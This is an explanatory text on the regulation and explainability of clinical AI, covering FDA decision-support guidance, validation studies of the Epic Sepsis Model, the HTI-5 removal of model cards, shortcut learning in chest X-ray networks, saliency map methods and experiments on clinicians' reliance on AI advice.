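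- what is known and unknown about the individual patient, including missing or unexpected data.

The FDA expects this information even if the software is complex or proprietary. Developers may use another approach if it also lets clinicians review the basis of the advice. Machine learning is allowed, and the FDA lists it among the methods a developer might describe.

One of the FDA's examples shows how much detail the agency wants. A program uses a patient's record and the radiologist's report to suggest follow-up after a yearly mammogram. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites, and the decision is not urgent. The FDA still considers the program a device because clinicians cannot see which parts of the record it uses, whether the validation data were independent of the training data, or which variables most influenced the recommendation.

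That last objection comes close to requiring an explanation of every output. But the FDA does not recommend any test of faithfulness. A developer could use a post-hoc method to show "high lactate, low blood pressure" beside an alert, and a clinician could not tell whether those readings had caused the alert. The FDA suggests that some developers may need usability tests, but these show only whether clinicians can understand and use the information. EASA's guidance for cockpits also lacks a test of validity.

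The exemption also relies on developers to judge their own products. A company that believes its software meets all four conditions does not have to ask the FDA first.

### Urgent decisions and the 2026 changes

The FDA holds that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions cannot meet the fourth condition, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice. It cites automation bias, which can lead a clinician to follow bad advice or miss a problem because no alert appeared. The FDA argues that this bias is stronger when people have to act quickly.

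The previous guidance, from 2022, was stricter about the third condition. Software counted as a device if it gave a single recommendation or a risk score for a specific disease instead of a list of options. The law firm Covington notes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the 2022 guidance drew criticism. In the version of 6 January 2026, the FDA said it did not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, as long as only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The FDA can withdraw this enforcement policy more easily than Congress can repeal an exemption.

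The FDA also changed where urgency counts. In 2022 it had treated urgency as a reason to fail the third condition. The January 2026 version moved the discussion to the fourth, but an article in the National Law Review pointed out that the old wording survived in at least one place, perhaps by oversight. On 29 January the FDA reissued the guidance to delete it. The move changes little in practice, because the new leniency applies only to software that meets the fourth condition, and urgent software does not. These pairs of examples show where the FDA draws the line:

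| FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | FDA still oversees as a device |
|---|---|
| Risk of future heart attacks and similar events | Risk of such an event in the next 24 hours |
| Choice of care for chronic low back pain | Choice of care for back pain after an injury |
| Risk of death 90 days or a year after a lung transplant | Risk of death during an operation, from near real-time measurements |

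### A secret formula for sepsis

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages organs. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) cites an estimate of 1.7 million adult hospitalisations for sepsis a year in the United States, and studies linking each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality. In 2018, Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, released the Epic Sepsis Model to warn hospitals of sepsis early. The program gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 and updates it every 15 minutes. Hospitals choose the score that triggers an alert.

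The first version used logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of facts about the patient into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …)).

Each x is an item from the record, such as temperature, and each w is its weight. Epic used the same weights at every hospital. With the list of inputs and weights, an auditor could recalculate any score and see how much each item contributed. But the model was proprietary, so the main obstacle was commercial secrecy, and better methods for explaining neural networks would not remove it.

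Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, list the use of antibiotics as a predictor among the possible reasons for the first version's poor results. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so a score that rises because of the order gives the doctor little new information. A hospital that knew the model's inputs could have spotted this problem before turning on the alerts.

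### The Michigan study

In June 2021 another team led by Andrew Wong, at the University of Michigan, published an independent test of the first version. HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021) gives the cohort as 27,697 patients with 38,455 hospitalisations between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalisations. With alerts at a score of 6 or more, the results were:

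| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The sepsis alert had a sensitivity of 33% and a specificity of 83%, according to Patient Safety Solutions, a website on medical errors. Its positive predictive value was 12%. At these rates, a ward with 100 admissions would see alerts for about 18 patients, two of whom would have sepsis. Another four or five patients would develop sepsis without an alert. Staff would have to assess about eight patients for each case of sepsis the alert correctly identified.

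Even that figure makes the model look more useful than it was, because clinicians had already begun treating many of the true cases. The alerts identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time. These may be the patients an alert could help most, but they were 1 in 38 of those alerted.

Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study, arguing that the researchers had not allowed for the tuning hospitals do before using the model. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepted that Epic's own analysis was not wrong but objected that it defined sepsis by billing codes. Hospitals assign these codes for payment, and the codes are a poor guide to when sepsis began. A model whose score rises only after treatment has started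 can still match the codes well, but it is of little use as an early warning.

Epic had a point about tuning, because a hospital can catch more cases by lowering the threshold, though it will also get more false alarms. But changing the threshold cannot fix a model that ranks patients badly. Researchers measure the ranking with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a random patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that independent tests of the first version gave values from 0.47 to 0.83. A hospital could not have known from Epic's figures where in that range its own value would fall.

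### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. This makes it harder to understand than a weighted sum, even for someone with full access. Epic also adapts it to each hospital's past patients and trains it on Sepsis-3, a clinical definition based on suspected infection and signs of organ damage. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, and more than 100 organisations still used the original.

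Wong, Currey and colleagues tested both versions on 227,091 hospital encounters, including emergency visits, at four health systems. The new version was better at every site. To compare them, they set each site's threshold so that the new version caught 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis. The "patients flagged" row below is 1 divided by the positive predictive value.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
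|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed for an alert | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Patients flagged per true case | 7.7 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| High scores per correct warning, next 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| High scores per correct warning, next 4 hours | 69 | 60 | 24 | 43 |
| Median warning before sepsis (hours) | 7.3 | 10.3 | 1.9 | 4.2 |

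A ward's workload from sepsis alerts depends on whether staff respond once per patient or to every high score. If they assess each patient once, when the score first crosses the threshold, they assess four to eight patients for each true case. But the software produces a new score every 15 minutes, and a patient can stay above the threshold for hours. If staff respond to every high score to find sepsis that will begin within four hours, they must deal with 24 to 69 scores for each correct one. A hospital can greatly reduce the number of alerts by silencing repeats for eight hours, but most of the remaining alerts will still be false.

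The thresholds also differ too much for one hospital to copy another's. If Michigan raised its threshold from 14 to Emory's 37, it would get fewer false alarms but miss more than the 40% of sepsis cases it misses now.

Some patients meet the sepsis criteria before the software can give a useful prediction. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who met the criteria in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as missed lowers the share of cases caught there from 60% to 42%. Doctors may have recognised many of them on arrival without help, but a hospital that expects the software to cover every patient needs the lower figure.

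The study's definition of sepsis may make the model look better than it is. Under its version of Sepsis-3, a patient counts as a case only if clinicians took a culture and gave antibiotics. An alert that prompts a doctor to do both can therefore help the patient meet the definition, and the alert is then counted as correct. The researchers found no significant change in sepsis rates after the hospitals adopted the new version of the model, which suggests that this effect was small. They did not test whether the alerts saved lives.

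### Would the model meet the fourth condition?

The FDA does not appear to have ruled publicly on the Epic Sepsis Model, so this is an analysis of how its guidance would apply. The guidance includes a very similar example, in which software analyses a patient's medical information to detect a life-threatening condition "such as stroke or sepsis" and sends an alarm to a clinician. The FDA considers this software a device and says it fails the third and fourth conditions because it gives a specific diagnostic output and supports urgent decisions.

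At the four health systems, the model triggered real-time alerts for sepsis, so in that use it would very probably fail the rule's test. Better disclosure would not change the result, because the decision would be just as urgent even if Epic published every tree and showed a perfectly faithful explanation beside each score.

The strongest reply is that a sepsis alert leaves more time than the FDA assumes. The median warning time was between two and ten hours, and a nurse can check a patient's temperature, blood pressure and recent results in minutes. A hospital could also use the scores only to draw up a daily list of patients for review. But the FDA's examples suggest that it interprets urgency broadly, because it also classes software that predicts whether a patient with heart failure will need to go to hospital as supporting time-critical decisions. A daily list would also not resolve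 another problem, under the first condition, which is that the model may rely on vital signs taken often enough to form a pattern.

Epic could still sell the software if it failed the conditions, but would need to take it through one of the FDA's review routes. The FDA authorised other sepsis software, Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore, in April 2024. A review of the Epic model could require evidence of accuracy at several hospitals, which independent researchers have so far had to supply.

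### From HTI-1 to HTI-5

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), another federal body, has regulated tools like the sepsis model through the electronic health record systems that contain them. ONC certifies these systems, and hospitals rely on certified systems to take part in some Medicare programs. In late 2023 ONC finalised a rule known as HTI-1, which required developers to disclose 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool they supplied as part of a certified system. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) describes this as the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified record systems.

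The attributes, often called a model card, cover who built and funded a tool, its intended use and patients, and its known risks, training data, validation, performance and maintenance plans. Since January 2025, developers have had to make this information available to users and apply risk management to the tools, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a post on a medical blog. In a letter to ONC, the California Attorney General (2026) compared the card to a nutrition label.

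ONC proposed abolishing the model cards in December 2025, as part of a rule called HTI-5. The proposal would have removed 34 of the 60 certification criteria and revised seven. The final rule, released on 26 October 2026, removes only 14, and Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, reports that ONC had significantly scaled back its plans. But the final rule still abolishes the model cards and the risk management duty. It takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by GAO, Congress's audit agency.

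### Less paperwork or fewer checks

ONC justifies the change by arguing that clinicians rarely opened the cards while treating patients, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination. The law firm Reed Smith reports in *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* that ONC also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility. If paperwork delays a tool that detects sepsis earlier, the delay could harm patients.

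There is less evidence for the size of that benefit. The government expects the whole rule to save $1.55 billion, but that total does not separate out the cost of the cards. The EHR Association (2026), which represents suppliers of record systems, welcomed several of ONC's changes but did not mention the cards. Epic's model was in hundreds of hospitals before the duty began, so the lack of federal paperwork had certainly let it spread quickly. But it also spread before outsiders knew how badly it could perform. A small company might find the paperwork a much greater burden than Epic does.

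A large majority of the public comments opposed removing the cards, according to Nonalgorithmic. Some commenters pointed out that the main readers were the hospital staff who buy software and monitor its safety, not bedside clinicians. A purchasing committee needs information about a model's training data before the hospital starts using the alerts, even though few nurses would look it up during one.

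The exemption also weakens ONC's argument that safety is the FDA's responsibility. The law removes some decision support from FDA oversight because clinicians are supposed to be able to check it themselves. Nonalgorithmic slightly overstates the gap when it concludes that the rule against discrimination will be the only federal minimum for many such tools. An exempt product must still let clinicians review the basis of its advice, and the disclosures the FDA recommends overlap with much of the card. But those disclosures do not include who funded the tool or how the developer will maintain it, and the FDA does not routinely check them for products it never reviews.

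The sepsis model appears to be a device under the FDA's guidance, but hospitals have used it widely with no apparent FDA clearance. For hospitals that run it, HTI-5 would remove a disclosure duty that applied whether or not the FDA acted.

A card could not have replaced a local test. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 for the second version, close to what independent researchers found. But the positive predictive value was twice as high in Oregon as at Michigan, and a hospital could not have predicted its own value from Epic's range. The card is still useful because it gives the hospital a figure to test and describes the patients whose data produced it.

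Hospitals can still demand the same information in their contracts, and Nonalgorithmic advises them to do so again with every update. Large hospital groups have the bargaining power and the statisticians for this, but small hospitals may have neither. They may also have too few patients for a precise test. To measure a sensitivity of about 60% to within 5 percentage points, at 95% confidence, a hospital needs roughly

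1.96² × 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.05² ≈ 369 sepsis cases.

At MetroHealth, where 1.8% of the encounters analyzed involved sepsis, that means about 20,500 encounters. A hospital with the same rate and 5,000 encounters a year would need about four years to collect them, and Epic could change the model in the meantime.

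## Testing the explanations given by chest X-ray networks

A medical network's accuracy can change between hospitals because the patients differ or because the network never learned to recognise the disease. In shortcut learning, the network instead relies on a feature that accompanies the right answer in its training data but has no medical connection with it. Test images from the same source usually contain the same feature, so they do not reveal the fault. An explanation of the network's outputs might reveal it, so shortcuts are a good test of whether explanations work.

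### A network that recognised the hospital

In *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks to find pneumonia on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They kept 3,807 X-rays from Indiana for external testing. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. The table gives the AUROC of a network trained on images from both hospitals.

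| Test images | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

The network did far better on the mixed images than on images from either hospital alone. AUROC is based on pairs of patients, and in the mixed set most pairs are a Mount Sinai patient with pneumonia and an NIH patient without it. Recognising the hospital is enough to rank these pairs correctly. Ranking patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate, without using the images, gave an AUROC of 0.861.

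A second network, trained to identify which hospital an image came from, was correct for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. One strong clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner to mark the patient's left or right side. Cropping out the corners would not have solved the problem. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 per image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

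Zech and colleagues tested whether the shortcut caused the inflated scores by building training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% but varied how the cases were split between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUROC on both hospitals | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
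| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

As the hospital became a better predictor of the diagnosis, the network's score rose on images from the hospitals it was trained on and fell on images from Indiana. The Indiana images included only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the Indiana scores have a margin of error of about 0.09, but the gap in the last row is much larger.

A hospital that trains and tests a network only on its own patients can have the same problem. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with no errors in 6,254 images, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. Only by looking through the images themselves did the researchers find one reason, which was that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers and the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed.

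### COVID-19 detectors and image markings

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many developers trained detectors on X-rays of infected patients from one source and uninfected patients from another. Any consistent difference between the sources then predicted the disease perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a detector using 408 positive images, collected from scientific papers and websites, and 112,120 negative images from the NIH. When they tested it on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain, it lost half of its predictive performance, and simpler networks did no better.

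DeGrave and colleagues then used saliency maps to look for the cause. The maps sometimes marked the lungs, but they also marked left/right tokens, arrows drawn on the published images, and the edges of the picture. For a second view, the researchers trained another pair of networks to turn negative X-rays into convincing positive ones and back again. These networks changed the haziness of the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but they also added and removed tokens and altered the brightness of the borders.

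Both methods only suggested what the detector might be using, so the researchers swapped the tokens between one positive and one negative image and ran the detector again. They measured the effect in log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the detector's probability of COVID-19. The swap raised the negative image's log odds by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million, enough to turn odds of a million to one against COVID-19 into roughly even odds. It lowered the positive image's log odds by 5.63, which divides the odds by about 280.

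As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None of these swaps lowered the positive image's score as much as swapping the token had, and only four raised the negative image's score as much. So the detector was responding to the token itself and not just to the picture being edited.

### How a saliency map is computed

The simplest saliency map uses the gradient. If S(x) is the network's score for a disease in image x, the map gives each pixel the value

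E(x) = ∂S/∂x,

which is how fast the score changes when that pixel gets slightly brighter. Take an image of two pixels and a model that computes S = 3x₁ − 2x₂. The map is (3, −2): brightening the first pixel by 0.1 raises the score by 0.3, and brightening the second by 0.1 lowers it by 0.2. For a model this simple, the map is a complete description of how each pixel affects the score.

In a deep network, the gradient describes only the effect of small changes to one image, so it can miss pixels that affect the score. Suppose that S = 1 − max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂) and both pixels have a brightness of 1. The score is 1, and slightly changing either pixel has no effect, so the map is (0, 0), even though making both pixels black would reduce the score to 0. A method called integrated gradients avoids this by averaging each pixel's gradient over a series of images that brighten from black to the original,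 then multiplying that average by the pixel's total change in brightness. Here, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the series and 0 for the second, so each pixel gets 0.5 and the two values add up to the score. DeGrave and colleagues used a version that starts from many real X-rays instead of one black image.

Grad-CAM, the most common method in medical imaging, works on a later stage of the network. An image network's last convolutional layer produces feature maps, coarse grids that show where in the image a learned pattern appears. In a design common in chest X-ray research, a picture 224 pixels wide produces 1,024 feature maps of 7 × 7 cells, so each cell covers a square 32 pixels wide. Grad-CAM gives each feature map Aᵏ a weight, which is its average gradient over the Z cells, and then adds up the weighted maps:

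aₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

mapᵢⱼ = max(0, Σₖ aₖAᵏᵢⱼ).

Here is an example with three feature maps of four cells each, for a pneumonia score:

| Learned pattern | Weight | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazy lung | 0.5 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clear lung | −1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Metal token | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Weighted sum | | 2 | −2 | 0 | 3 |
| Grad-CAM map | | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

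The brightest cell contains the token, which should make a developer suspicious. The clear lung disappears from the map because it counts against pneumonia and the formula replaces negative values with zero. A real map also lacks the names in the first column, since nobody labels a network's patterns. The viewer sees only a coloured patch and has to guess what the network detected there.

### Maps that ignored the network

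A saliency map can explain a network only if it depends on what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this by replacing the weights of trained networks with random ones, layer by layer from output to input, and redrawing the maps at each step. By the end the networks could no longer recognise anything, so a useful map should have changed completely.

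| Method | How it works | Effect of randomising the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Slope of the score for each pixel | Map changes |
| Grad-CAM | Weighted sum of feature maps | Map changes |
| Integrated gradients | Average slope along a series of images | Looks similar, but positive and negative values no longer match |
| Guided backpropagation | Gradient, with negative values removed at each ReLU | Almost no change |
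| Guided Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM multiplied by guided backpropagation | Almost no change |

A second test used networks trained on images with shuffled labels. The networks memorised more than 95% of these labels but did no better than chance on new images. On a handwritten zero, guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit, even though the network had not learned to recognise digits.

Adebayo and colleagues compared these maps to the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without any training. The outline of a bird looks like a sensible explanation for the answer "bird", however the network reached that answer. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, points out that some of the failing methods had scored well on other measures of quality.

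The evidence against guided backpropagation is not conclusive. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the test result depends on the images. If an image contains one object on a plain background, there is little else for a method to mark, even in a random network. When each image contained two objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation marked the correct object in the trained network and produced a visibly different map for a random one. Passing such a test is still only a minimum requirement, because a map can change with the weights and still misidentify the feature that mattered.

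### Maps compared with radiologists' markings

In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021) tested whether saliency maps mark the places where radiologists see disease. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on a set of X-rays, and a separate group of radiologists outlined them again to show how closely people agree. The researchers then compared seven saliency methods with the first set of outlines, using two measures. The first is the area shared by the map and the outline, divided by the total area they cover together. If a map marks 30 squares, the radiologists mark 50, and 20 of these are in both, the result is 20/60, or 0.33. The second is the hit rate, which is how often the brightest point on the map falls inside the outline.

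Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven, but its overlap was about a quarter lower on average than that of the second group of radiologists, and its hit rate was 29% lower. It did worst on lung lesions, where its overlap was about three-quarters lower. It also generally did worse on findings that were small, had complex shapes or appeared in several places, all of which a grid of 7 × 7 cells would represent poorly. But on two findings, including consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid), it overlapped with the outlines better than the second group did.

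The network could also be accurate when its map was poor. It identified tubes, pacemakers and other support devices with an AUROC of 0.969, but the map's brightest point was on the device in only 36% of cases. Saporta and colleagues caution that it is hard to tell whether the network or the saliency method causes this mismatch. The network may have recognised the devices from something nearby, and the map may have shown this correctly.

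Agreement with radiologists does not test whether a map is faithful to the network. If a network detects pneumonia from a metal token, a perfectly faithful map will mark the token and score zero for overlap with the area radiologists mark. A useless method that always marked the lungs would score much better. *PulmoX-Net*, published in May 2026, reports a clinician review of 100 Grad-CAM maps from a chest X-ray network, in which 93% focused at least partly on the lungs or chest. The review covered only correctly classified images, and 9% of the maps still showed visible attention to artefacts.

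### Counterfactuals, concepts and sparse autoencoders

Newer methods are designed to show what the network found as well as where. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed 51 studies, up to November 2025, in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. Grad-CAM was still the most common method, used in 20 studies, while five studies used counterfactuals and five used concept-based methods.

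A counterfactual image is an edited version of the patient's image that would have changed the network's answer, like the transformed X-rays that DeGrave and colleagues produced. If the edit clears a hazy patch from the lung, it shows the viewer that the haze mattered. In the largest study in the review, 118 people each saw one of three kinds of explanation, and counterfactuals scored better on understanding, trust and satisfaction than two methods that highlight regions of the image. The participants were not medical experts, and none of these measures shows whether they could spot a wrong diagnosis. The program that edits the image may also change details the network never used, so a developer has to run the network on the edited image, and ideally on versions with each change made separately.

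A concept bottleneck network first estimates findings that a doctor would recognise, such as fluid around the lung, and calculates the diagnosis only from those estimates. A radiologist who sees no fluid can set that estimate to zero and check how the diagnosis changes. IDx-DR's separate lesion detectors follow a similar idea. In a study of pregnancy ultrasound at six hospitals, 46 clinicians evaluated concept-based explanations, and one kind, outlines of the anatomy, was useful in 72% of cases. But a bottleneck network might still use shortcuts, such as estimating "fluid" from a token in the corner of the image.

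Sparse autoencoders deal with the problem that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder takes a layer's outputs, h, and rewrites them as a sum of features dₖ from a large learned dictionary. Training adjusts the dictionary and the strengths fₖ to keep this cost low:

‖h − Σ fₖdₖ‖² + λ Σ |fₖ|.

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, and the second favours using only a few features for each image. If one feature were active only on X-rays with a metal token, a developer could set it to zero and see whether the pneumonia score fell, which would directly test for a shortcut inside the network. Sparse autoencoders are not among the 33 clinician-evaluated methods that Ud Din and colleagues list, so it is unknown whether they would help a doctor with a patient's scan.

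### Clinicians and a biased model

The US rule on decision support is based on the assumption that clinicians who can see the basis of a recommendation will notice when it is wrong. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested this assumption in a randomised experiment published in 2023. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each participant read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, with X-rays and laboratory results, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease each were to be a cause.

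Participants first worked on two cases without AI help. They then saw six cases with predictions from an AI model, which the researchers had deliberately biased in three of the cases. Half the participants also saw heatmaps showing which parts of the X-ray the model had used. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps marked bones, because low bone density is a sign of age.

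| AI model | Accuracy without heatmaps | Accuracy with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | – |
| Standard | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased model reduced clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Adding heatmaps recovered only about two of those points, a difference that was not statistically significant. The confidence interval ranges from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so a modest benefit is possible, but even a 7.2-point gain would leave clinicians less accurate than they were without the model.

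The heatmaps failed even though they were faithful to the model, correctly marking bones when it was using bones. To catch the error, a clinician had to notice that the colour was outside the lungs, work out that this made the pneumonia score unreliable, and then disregard the score. Developers know to look for such signs, but a clinician may take the map as confirmation that the software has examined the X-ray.

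### Persuasive explanations

Written explanations can be more persuasive than saliency maps. In *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024), 85 doctors and medical students, none of them specialist radiologists, each judged 80 X-rays with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. They saw 20 X-rays with the advice alone, 20 with a saliency map, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both. All the advice came from the same network, although participants believed they were using four different ones.

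When the advice was wrong, participants given a written explanation were 6.2 percentage points less accurate than those given a saliency map, and 7.3 points less accurate than those given both. Participants still ranked written explanations first and saliency maps last, and thought the system with saliency maps was less accurate than the one with text.

Three radiologists had also rated how medically correct each explanation was. When the advice was right and the explanation good, or the advice wrong and the explanation poor, participants who saw both text and map were 6.3 points more accurate than those who saw no explanation. But when the advice was wrong and the explanation medically sound, participants were about 10 points more likely to accept the advice with text alone than with no explanation. Improving the wording of explanations without improving the diagnoses could therefore make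 the system more dangerous.

Clinicians often follow wrong advice even without an explanation. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When a suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among the least experienced readers and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which probably encouraged the readers to trust the rest.

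Some cases mislead both people and software, so a doctor who agrees with an AI's wrong answer isn't necessarily showing automation bias. In a 2026 simulation of primary care visits, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors who could see the AI's wrong suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis in 57% of cases. Doctors who could not see the suggestion made the same mistake in 40%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Without the second group, the AI's influence would have appeared much larger than it was.

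### Trials with better results

Some studies report a clear benefit from heatmaps. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, from February 2026, three radiologists read 912 CT images, first without Grad-CAM heatmaps and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and they read about 25% faster. But they had already examined the same images once when they saw the heatmaps. The heatmaps also showed where the AI had detected a possible tumour, so the gain may come from this information and not from insight into the AI's reasoning.

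Many of the positive results in Ud Din and colleagues' review may have the same weakness. The table counts only studies that measured an outcome directly.

| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians understood the explanation | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust in the system | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
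| Resistance to wrong advice | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

To isolate the effect of an explanation, a study has to compare AI advice that includes the explanation with the same advice without it. In one of the better studies in the review, 35 neurosurgeons diagnosed brain scans with 82.5% accuracy on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a saliency map. Most of the six-point gain came with the prediction, and the map added less than a point, which was not significant. In a working emergency department, 45 physicians did not change their diagnoses after receiving AI predictions with Grad-CAM maps.

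More trust in a system is a benefit only if the system is reliable. In one of the six studies on wrong advice, clinicians followed deliberately incorrect predictions 86% of the time. Both studies with a positive result used designs meant to slow users down or show them contrasting explanations. The evidence as a whole is weak because about two-thirds of the 51 studies had ten or fewer clinicians and Ud Din and colleagues rated 31 at high risk of bias.

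The order in which people see information may also matter. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 study of radiography, accuracy generally fell when participants saw a heatmap and rose again when they also saw the AI's diagnosis and confidence. With only a heatmap, participants had to guess what the AI had concluded. A simple warning might work better than an explanation. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, from April 2026, reports that telling people about possible AI errors reduced the influence of biased advice, but its experiments used fictitious patients, diseases and tissue samples.

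### Three responses to opaque networks

Rudin argues that developers should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. The randomisation tests support her distrust of post-hoc methods, because people had been using maps that barely depended on the network. An interpretable model might also have helped in the Michigan experiment. A rule such as "age over 80: add 3 points" would be much easier to question than a coloured patch on a collarbone, although the experiment did not test this.

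Her case is harder to apply to X-rays, because no short list of rules can classify an image from its pixels. The nearest equivalents are concept bottlenecks and ProtoPNet, a design that compares parts of an image with learned examples. Ud Din and colleagues found only two clinician studies of each. A person also has to trust the network's measure of how closely a patch of lung resembles an example, and that measure can depend on features nobody intended.

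Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued in 2021 that current methods cannot reliably explain individual decisions to clinicians or patients. A heatmap shows where the network responded but not whether the response was sensible, and viewers tend to assume that the network used the same features they would have used. They recommended instead that networks be thoroughly validated on data from inside and outside the hospitals that supplied the training images. The clinician experiments fit this view well, and so does the work of Zech and colleagues, whose test on outside data revealed the inflated accuracy.

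However, outside validation can miss a shortcut that works everywhere. DeGrave and colleagues found that infected and uninfected patients were positioned differently in both collections, so a detector that used positioning could keep some of its accuracy in Spain. Networks could also recognise a patient's sex at new hospitals. If more men than women have a disease, a network can gain accuracy by recognising sex, but a doctor already knows the patient's sex and learns nothing new from this. Validation would have to compare the network with a simple model that uses only age, sex and how the technician took the X-ray. If the network did no better, its accuracy would not be evidence that it could recognise signs of the disease.

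DeGrave and colleagues take a third position, that explainable AI is "a prerequisite to clinical deployment". Their work best supports using explanations during development, as EASA also proposes for engineers. The saliency maps highlighted the tokens, and the researchers then confirmed by experiment that the network was using them. They had time, many images to compare, and the ability to edit an image and rerun the network, none of which a clinician with one patient has. Ghassemi and colleagues object mainly to explanations of individual decisions, so the two positions are compatible.

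Researchers can also find such faults without using explanations. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, a 2023 study, used networks that each respond to a single property, such as sharpness or contrast. If one of these networks can separate the positive images from the negative ones, the dataset contains a shortcut. The networks detected both sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a widely used public collection, and neither in three collections that medical professionals had assembled. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, from 2025, offers free tools for checking a collection before training. Both approaches can prevent faults that explanations would reveal only later, but the single-property networks detect only the kinds of shortcut their designers thought of.

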